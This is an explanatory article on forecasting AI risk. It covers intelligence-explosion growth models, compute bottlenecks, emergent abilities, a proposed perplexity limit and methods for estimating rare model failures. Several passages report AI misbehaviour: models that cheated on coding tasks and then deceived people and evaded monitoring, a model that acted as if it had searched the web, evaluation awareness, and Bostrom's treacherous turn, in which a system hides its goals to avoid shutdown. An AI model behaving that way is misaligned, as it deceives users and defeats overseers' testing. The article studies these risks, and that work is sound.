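| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 28 weeks | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, and λ − β determines how fast it accelerates, which is why the last two rows differ. Below the threshold, a chain of infections ends, but software at r = 0.67 keeps improving at a slower and slower rate.

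No real system can complete infinitely many doublings. Fixed hardware can do only so much even with perfect software, so β must eventually rise and push r below 1. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore includes the distance to that limit in its model. If only ten doublings remain, the third row of the table describes a thousandfold improvement in 5.2 years, which is much faster than the 10 years it would take at r = 1 but far from instant. The starting pace matters just as much, because automation that made the first doubling five times faster would also make all the later ones five times faster.

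### Estimates of r and the computing bottleneck

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examined how fast past research improved AI algorithms and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, meaning that r could be above 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) accepted that r may exceed 1 but called the evidence from historical studies imperfect and mixed across kinds of software.

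Estimating r is difficult partly because the number of researchers and their computing power grew at the same time. Suppose the number of researchers doubled every two years and software doubled every 16 months. Crediting the researchers with all of the progress gives r = 1.5. If 40 percent of the credit belongs to the extra computers they used for experiments, r for research labour alone is 0.9, and growth on fixed hardware slows down. The data also come from human researchers, and AI systems might duplicate each other's work more or less than people do.

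Eth and Davidson consider two further obstacles. Training a new system takes months, and testing ideas often requires expensive computing. They find that neither would necessarily stop the feedback, partly because better software also makes experiments and training runs cheaper.

Whitfill and Wu studied the second obstacle in detail. In their model, the elasticity of substitution σ describes how easily research labour can replace computing, and the condition for explosive growth depends on it:

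- If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing, and r only has to exceed 1.
- If σ equals 1, (1 − γ)r has to exceed 1, where γ is the weight of computing in research. With γ = 0.4, r has to exceed 1.67.
- If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing puts a ceiling on research effort. Growth then explodes only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible.

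The estimates of σ, which measures how easily labour and computing replace each other, use 27 company-years of data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. On their own, these trends give σ = 2.58, which suggests that labour and computing replace each other easily. But useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the newest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and a model based on it gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

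Both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments. When they changed how they calculated the price of computing, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the critical value. This reverses the conclusion about an explosion, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar.

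The second model also weakens the argument that better software will let researchers run experiments with less compute. If experiments have to keep pace with the largest models, and software reduces the compute needed for both in the same proportion, researchers can still run only the same number of experiments. The bottleneck would ease if AI systems became better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests. Estimates based on data up to 2024 cannot show whether they will.

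Later work has moved from full automation to the period before it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two benefits of better software: the same computers can do more AI research, and AI can take over tasks that only humans could do before. When research requires every kind of task, the first benefit adds little as long as the tasks still done by people limit overall progress. The analysis leaves out computing bottlenecks, so it does not address Whitfill and Wu's point.

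Cunningham and colleagues' model allows humans and AI to share the research. In it, κ is the percentage by which research speeds up, through more capable AI, when A rises by 1 percent. Acceleration sustains itself only if κ exceeds β. If AI did all the research on a fixed supply of computers, κ/β would equal r. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. By its rough calculation, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. The actual gain has been about 9 percent per point since the arrival of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision), though it has been rising.

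These figures put κ/β at about 0.6. The formula for chains of infection applies here too. If human effort keeps growing at a steady rate and nothing else changes, the feedback eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. Software can therefore improve much faster even when the feedback is well below the threshold. At a ratio of 0.9 the multiplier would be 10, so a small error in either percentage matters more as the ratio nears the threshold.

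### What figures from AI companies show about r

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that its agents completed 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent, but the mix of tasks also changed, and researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

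The figures are evidence that AI can replace more research labour, which the model requires before r matters. They provide little evidence about r itself, which depends on how much additional software progress comes from additional research. Suppose, generously, that agents took over 46 percent of all research time and did that work instantly, while people still had to do the rest. Research would go 1/0.54, or 1.85, times as fast, compared with 1.3 times as fast at 23 percent. Doubling the share would therefore speed up research by about 40 percent, but neither speedup measures how quickly ideas are getting harder to find.

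The running time of OpenAI's agents is also an imperfect measure of useful research. It rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, but OpenAI had cautioned in an earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* and published in September 2026, that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output.

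The September report also contains a small piece of evidence that computing may be the bottleneck. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the computing devoted to that class of model fell by 59 percent, and increased use of other models made up for about 85 percent of the fall. This suggests that researchers had more experiments waiting than computers to run them on, but the report does not show how valuable the substitute experiments were.

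A better test is whether the software itself is improving faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and that growth in training computing did not explain it. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

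A doubled pace is strong evidence that the feedback exists, but it does not show that the feedback is above the threshold. With κ/β at 0.6, the growth model predicts an eventual 2.5-fold increase without any self-sustaining acceleration. To show that r exceeds 1, researchers would have to see the pace keep rising while staff and computing stayed constant, but both have been growing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He argues that, by a simple extrapolation, AI could be less than a year from fully improving itself. However, a shortage of experiments would start to slow research only once research labour became plentiful, so the lack of a shortage at twice the old pace is weak evidence that there would be none at ten times that pace.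 *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* names another possible bottleneck in its title, but leaves open whether the feedback from AI to AI research depends on that kind of work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to forecasts that rely on test scores. Extrapolating from these scores suggests that by September 2026 the best models should be able to complete tasks of about 27 hours 80% of the time. In OpenAI's internal data, that length is about 12 minutes. This gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts of when AI will do all of the research, but a low success rate today is compatible with any value of r.

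Companies may also struggle to tell when they have crossed a threshold they set themselves. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. Epidemiologists could estimate R for monkeypox from 147 separate chains of transmission, whereas AI research has a single history and its participants keep much of the data secret.

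### From a threshold to a distribution of losses

Even a reliable estimate of the distance to a threshold would not show how much harm follows from crossing it. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect the two. In the model, a control parameter α varies at random. Below a critical value α_c, an AI system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above it, the system jumps to another state and causes a loss Y. The main theorem states that for large losses y,

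P(Y > y) = P(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. If this were right, the chance of an extreme loss would be practically the same as the chance of crossing the threshold, and a regulator could limit the first by monitoring α.

The theorem can't be right as stated. If the chance of crossing the threshold is 2 percent, the formula keeps the chance of a loss above y near 2 percent however large y becomes, but that chance must fall to zero if the loss is always finite. The error is in the proof, which assumes that the loss grows without bound as α approaches α_c from above. Under that assumption, the largest losses come from values of α just past the threshold, so the right-hand side should be the chance that α lies between α_c and α_c + η(y), which shrinks to zero as y grows.

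Perrier's worked example, based on the fold, breaks the theorem's assumption in the other direction. The distance between its new state and the old one is proportional to the square root of α − α_c, so the loss is small at the threshold and grows as α moves past it. For illustration, suppose α follows a bell curve, the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, and each further standard deviation adds one unit of loss. The chance of crossing the threshold is 2.3 percent, but the chance of losing more than two units is 0.003 percent, about 700 times smaller. The threshold does not create the heavy tail in Perrier's example, because the losses follow a power law only if α already does.

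A sounder version would specify the size of the jump. If crossing the threshold immediately causes a loss of at least J, then the chance of a loss that large is no smaller than the chance of crossing. The two chances are equal if nothing else can cause such a loss. This is the second mechanism from the example of the 200 disasters, and it requires a separate estimate of J.

Being near a threshold can also produce a power law, as outbreaks show. The expected chain is longer than y cases whenever R is within 1/y of 1. If R varies between outbreaks, with every value from 0.5 to 1 equally likely, the expected chain has a 20 percent chance of exceeding 10 cases and a 2 percent chance of exceeding 100. The same calculation for AI would require a measurable α and a known relationship between α and harm. Perrier mentions computing power, autonomy and the strength of attacks as candidates for α, but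 does not choose among them or fit the model to data.

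## Abrupt gains in AI abilities

An AI system can improve steadily while a particular ability, and the harm it permits, appears within a short time. Long tasks are the simplest example. If a system gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes a task of n steps with probability

P = pⁿ

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
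|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. A tester who runs the task a hundred times will almost certainly see only failures, and the same is true at 92 percent. At 99 percent, more than a third of attempts succeed.

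The change takes longer than it appears to in the table. P is roughly e^(−n(1−p)), so for success to rise from 10 to 90 percent on a task of any length, the error rate has to fall by a factor of about 22, or about four and a half halvings. METR tracks the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people need) that a model completes half the time. If errors occur at a constant rate, the horizon doubles whenever the error rate halves. *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, compared with 7 months in METR's earlier estimate. Success on a given task would rise from 10 to 90 percent in about 16 months at the faster pace and about 31 months at the slower one.

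A model with a long time horizon can still be unreliable. METR's David Rein explains the measure in the podcast episode AXRP's *47* (2026), which uses Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, as its example. If the error rate were constant, the model would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about four minutes or less.

Success can rise much more suddenly than under the simple formula if a system learns to correct its own mistakes or if some steps are harder than others. Suppose a system errs on 10 percent of steps but learns to correct nine in ten of its mistakes. Its effective error rate drops to 1 percent, and its success rate on the 100-step task rises from 0.003 percent to 37 percent, although its first attempts are no better than before. Now suppose another system is 99.9 percent reliable on 99 steps and 1 percent reliable on the last. Its average reliability is 98.9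 percent, but it completes the task less than 1 percent of the time. Once it masters the last step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time, although its average reliability has risen by only one percentage point.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Its examples included multi-step reasoning. Models up to a certain size scored no better than chance, and larger ones scored well above it, so simply extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability.

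In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps were a "mirage" produced by the scoring. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, so it turns steady progress on each digit into a jump, as in the table. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the jumps disappear when researchers instead measure the probability a model gives to each correct token (a word, a number or a fragment of one). That probability rises smoothly with the model's size.

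Multiple-choice tests have a similar cutoff. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 24 percent and splits the rest equally among three wrong ones. It picks a wrong answer and scores 0 on that question. If the probability of the right answer rises to 26 percent, the model picks it and scores 1.

Scoring does not explain every case. Wei and colleagues had already reported in their appendix that three of their jumps remained when models received partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) used two exam-style benchmarks to test models at intermediate points in training. It measured accuracy and two continuous scores, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities). All three measures began to improve only after the pretraining loss, the model's average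 error in predicting text, fell below a certain value. A gradual rise from a definite starting point is a weaker result than a jump, but a scoring cutoff can't explain it.

Random variation in training can also produce a real jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models with different random seeds and tested them on tasks such as adding numbers longer than those in training. It scored each answer on its worst-predicted token, a continuous measure, and the results still fell into two clusters, one of runs that had learned the skill and one of runs that had not. The chance that a run learns the skill might rise gradually with model size, but a company that trains its largest model only once would see the ability either present or absent.

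How often real jumps occur is still unclear. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that disputes the mirage explanation, lists further tasks on which jumps remain when performance is scored differently. The survey covers papers found by searching for the phrase "emergent abilities", which favours studies of reported jumps, so it can't be used to estimate how often jumps occur.

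### Forecasts from smaller models

Researchers can sometimes measure a tiny but rising success rate by letting a model try a problem repeatedly until it succeeds. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes this method, called PassUntil. A model with a 0.003 percent success rate would need about 38,000 attempts on average, but researchers could then see the rate double or triple in the next model while an ordinary test still showed zero. The method needs an easy and reliable way to recognise a success. Snell and colleagues (2024) instead gave smaller models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear earlier, and then fitted a curve to the shift.

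Researchers can also look for a precursor inside the model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed and studied induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on a component that reads the previous token, and the time at which this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977, 95 percent interval 0.911 to 0.995). The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15 percent of the run. Howe limits the result to small models and to abilities with a known precursor. Nobody has identified such a component for an ability like planning a cyberattack.

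Forecasts of benchmark scores cover much larger models, but a low average error can be misleading when success rates are near zero. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) gives more weight to the tokens that matter for a task and reports a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴ when predicting scores during training. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a typical error of one percentage point, which is excellent for a score of 60 percent but too large to distinguish a success rate of 0.003 percent from one of 1 percent. Someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 3 percent chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate, and a more than 99.9 percent chance at the higher rate.

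The best-known scaling laws predict loss, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that forecasts of task performance have been much noisier. One reason is that post-training, the training that follows pretraining, can leave models built with similar computing far apart in ability. The study therefore estimates the upper edge of what models reach with a given amount of computing, which is also the more useful quantity for safety. *Signal and Noise* (2025) addresses another source of error, random fluctuation in benchmark scores, by measuring the ratio of the score differences between models to this fluctuation. When a benchmark's ratio is low, small models' scores are a poor basis for predicting those of large models.

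Even a trend line that fits past data well can give poor forecasts if the trend changes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came roughly when companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted about half the actual gain. One of the four measures of progress that Epoch AI compared showed no acceleration.

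### Harms that give no partial credit

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the question of whether abrupt gains are a mirage concerns what counts as mastering a task as well as the mathematical form of the score. An all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for harms that require complete success. An intruder who gets through nine of a company's ten defences may gain nothing, and a weapon with one defective part may not work. For these harms, a jump in the score is a jump in danger, though a smooth score is still useful for predicting when the jump will come. Partial credit better describes harms such as spam or petty fraud, where each extra success does a little more damage.

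Real attackers can also succeed earlier than one would expect from tests of single, unaided attempts. An attacker with a 0.003 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 93 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100,000 attempts. Repeated attempts work for guessing at a software flaw on one's own machine, but much less well if the first failure alerts the defenders. Human help also raises the chance of success. If a skilled person handles 90 of the 100 steps, a system that is 90 percent reliable on each step completes the remaining ten 35 percent of the time.

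Progress has been fast on the Remote Labor Index, an all-or-nothing measure. AI agents receive real freelance projects, and the index is the share of results that are at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

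If every project were a chain of the same number of steps, the error rate would have fallen by a factor of ln(0.025)/ln(0.413), or about 4.2. Halving the error rate twice in 13 months would then be enough to increase acceptable projects sixteenfold. Real projects vary in length, which makes the success rate rise more gradually as errors fall, so the true fall in errors was probably larger. The two scores are compatible with either steady improvement or sudden mastery of a step that many projects share. Partial marks for the failed projects would help distinguish these explanations.

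Benchmark scores change fastest in the middle of their range, so any one benchmark is a poor guide to the overall pace of AI progress. Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 percent, while GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent, close to the practical limit, which is about 93 percent because some questions contain errors.

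### The proposal to limit perplexity

If scores on tasks can jump, a smoother measure might be a better basis for a limit. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should compare their models by how well they predict text. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, so L is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40 percent would have a loss of about 0.92.

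According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

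OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea a week later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold, but that they did not say where the first threshold should be or who would check compliance.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but objects that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. The Chinese columnist 极客慢生活 (2026) lists the figures behind this objection in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.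 GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also expects a limit to change what companies do. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports the concern that companies would push reinforcement learning harder, despite its alignment problems, and use the delay to find better training methods. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment cited by 极客慢生活, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, which suggests why a harder push on reinforcement learning matters.

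Researchers can partly measure how much AI would still improve if a limit stopped companies from reducing loss further. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, those with the same loss improved 52 percent as fast as the best such models overall (95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent). If this held for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. However, the estimate comes from a period without a limit, and companies that could no longer reduce loss would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

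Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. For example, if two models predict a text equally well but the second divides it into 30 percent more tokens, a loss of 0.90 for the first corresponds to 0.69 for the second, which is inside Pachocki's window. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference.

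Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, although it may be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice anything so obvious but worry about subtler versions. They still favour a limit because it would slow development and could be amended. They would prefer one that also restricts the build-up of unused training methods.

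The main difficulty with setting a safety threshold on loss is that loss is an average over tokens. Suppose a dangerous ability depends on one token in a thousand, and the model's probability of getting that token right rises from 1 to 99 percent. This lowers the average loss by only 0.0046. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. At that rate, a drop of 0.0046 would have been about eleven weeks of ordinary progress, and the loss curve would not have shown that the model had gained a dangerous ability.

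Since February 2026 the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace but only about five months at the new one, so even the smooth measure did not give a stable forecast. Pachocki writes of the next window, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He says the weaknesses of his proposal include its neglect of post-training and the gap between loss and tests that developers can act on.

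Du and colleagues' results support Pachocki's view that abilities can emerge at a particular loss. However, developers can identify that loss only after training a model that has the ability, so loss is more useful for deciding when to pause than for finding where danger starts. A pause could still help if developers set the loss limit early and lifted it only once their monitoring had improved.

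### Testing below the danger line

AI developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are dangerous abilities, such as substantially helping a novice to build a biological weapon, at which a company commits to stronger safeguards. Because an ability can appear between two tests, companies have tried to leave a safety margin. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. It aimed to trigger the safeguards while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the dangerous ability.

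If the error rate per step on a long task falls by a factor f between the warning line and the point where danger begins, a model that will later succeed with probability s succeeds now with probability of about s^f. If danger begins at a 50 percent success rate, the warning line has to be at 18 percent for f = 2.5 and at 0.1 percent for f = 10. At 0.1 percent, a test with 100 attempts would show no success about nine times in ten. A company therefore has to know how fast errors are falling before it can say how wide its margin is.

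Testing individual steps gives earlier warning than testing the whole task, if the testers include the hardest step. Testers can also supply a hint or a tool where the model gets stuck, to find out whether one missing skill is keeping it from using the others. Training the model further on the task and allowing repeated attempts show more closely what a determined user could achieve.

A margin measured in training computing has the same weakness as a limit on loss if reinforcement learning or better tools supply most of the gain. Anthropic has since added a measure of finished models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes its use in the safety evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview. The index places models and tests on one scale, using a method from educational testing. In the simplest version, a model of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability

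1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability is five units below a problem's difficulty solves it 0.7 percent of the time, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty solves it half the time. Results on easier tests can raise the index steadily while the score on a hard test stays near zero, so the index gives some warning of the later rise. It also includes gains from reinforcement learning that loss leaves out. But the formula assumes that one general ability determines performance on all the tests. If a dangerous task depends on a single missing skill, scores on it can be higher or lower than the formula predicts.

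## Rare AI behaviour that tests miss

An AI system can pass thousands of tests and still cause harm after its release. The harmful behaviour may be too rare to turn up in the sample, or it may occur only under conditions the tests did not include. Running more tests of the same kind makes rare behaviour more likely to turn up, but it won't reveal behaviour that depends on untested conditions.

By the rule of three, a system with no failures in 10,000 tests could still have a failure rate of 0.03 percent. Over 100 million uses, that would allow up to 30,000 failures. To lower that limit to ten failures, the company would need 30 million tests without a failure.

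### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Recording only whether each test passed or failed discards information. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures in a much larger number of queries:

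1. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. They convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. They extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

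A straight line on this scale is the exponential case of extreme value theory. In terms of the probability p_n for the riskiest of n queries, it means that

−ln p_n = C n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants that come from the fitted line. Suppose −ln p is 12 for the riskiest query in 100 and 9 for the riskiest in 1,000. It has fallen by a quarter, so the line predicts that it will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase.

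| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance of failure per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.63% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.80 | 2.2% |

With these invented numbers, a tester who asked 1,000 queries once each would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing a failure. A million queries asked once each would produce about one failure on average, and most of the risk would come from queries that rarely fail.

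Jones and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic's Claude models, with queries designed to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000, and the overall chance of a failure in up to 500,000. Their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of about a factor of 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the method based on the top ten scores.

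Most of these experiments tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation, rather than the probability of every harmful answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to billions of queries, since this extends the line only slightly on a logarithmic plot. But a short stretch of line on such a plot can cover an enormous range, as with the curves fitted to war deaths, and a query that triggers a separate mechanism would not fall on the line.

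The forecasts also assume that queries after release resemble the test queries. But attackers change their wording when an attempt fails, and users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues did not test how such changes affect the accuracy of their forecasts.

### Estimating very small probabilities

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions when it produced only its most likely response, but to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 random responses. Small changes in wording can also greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. The team had another model reword the questions without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about making someone feel inferior, this raised the estimated chance of a harmful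 answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

No one could measure a chance of 5 in a trillion by asking the question repeatedly. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the copy, and corrected for the alteration. If q(x) is the probability of an answer x in the altered copy and p(x) its probability in the original, the estimate from k samples is

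(1/k) Σ [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] h(x_i)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy once in ten. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 50 contain that answer, and each counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would probably have shown nothing.

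The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, but it requires access to the model's internal workings and a reliable way to recognise harmful answers. Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30 percent of their reworded questions to accurately predict the worst risks among the other 70 percent. However, the random split probably put versions of the same question in both groups, so the test was easier than forecasting new kinds of questions.

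Another approach divides a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one input in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, the ninth level has a probability of one in a billion. At each step, the researcher discards the milder cases and generates new ones near the more severe ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used this approach to estimate how often inputs from a specified distribution make a model choose a particular word or fragment next, a problem set up in Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

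Parulekar and Liu used models with one, two or four layers, far smaller than any commercial system. Their method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but an older method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. Methods that search for inputs that trigger the word sometimes found none and estimated its probability as zero, which a safety team could mistake for proof that the behaviour is impossible.

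*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied similar steps to commercial models without access to their internal workings, and needed as few as 200 queries for an estimate. It measured excessively long answers on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and also endless repetition on ten open models. The prompts were strings of word fragments generated by a mathematical rule, so the probabilities can be used to compare models but not to tell how often real users would see the behaviour.

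OpenAI addressed that problem in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) by taking real conversations with an older ChatGPT model and having a new model write the next answer. It used these answers to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

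A million simulated conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then correcting for the bias. But their worst forecast was for a behaviour common enough to sample. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

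### Behaviour that depends on being tested

A model can often tell tests from normal use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of those from real use. This does not show that the model behaves differently in tests. If it did, even a million repeated tests would provide no trials under the conditions of real use, and the rule of three would give no upper limit on how often a behaviour occurs there.

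In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a capable AI system could have a reason to behave well only while it is weak. Suppose a system has a goal that its developers would reject, and it can predict that they would retrain it or shut it down if they found out. Behaving well then serves its goal until it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. Bostrom called the resulting change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". Good behaviour before the change would not distinguish this system from a safe one.

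The argument depends on how often an unsafe system would misbehave in tests. Suppose developers initially think there is a 10 percent chance that their system is unsafe. If an unsafe system would never misbehave in tests, passing 10,000 of them leaves that chance at 10 percent. If it would misbehave in one test in 1,000 on average, it has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing all 10,000, and a clean record lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 10 percent to about 1 in 200,000.

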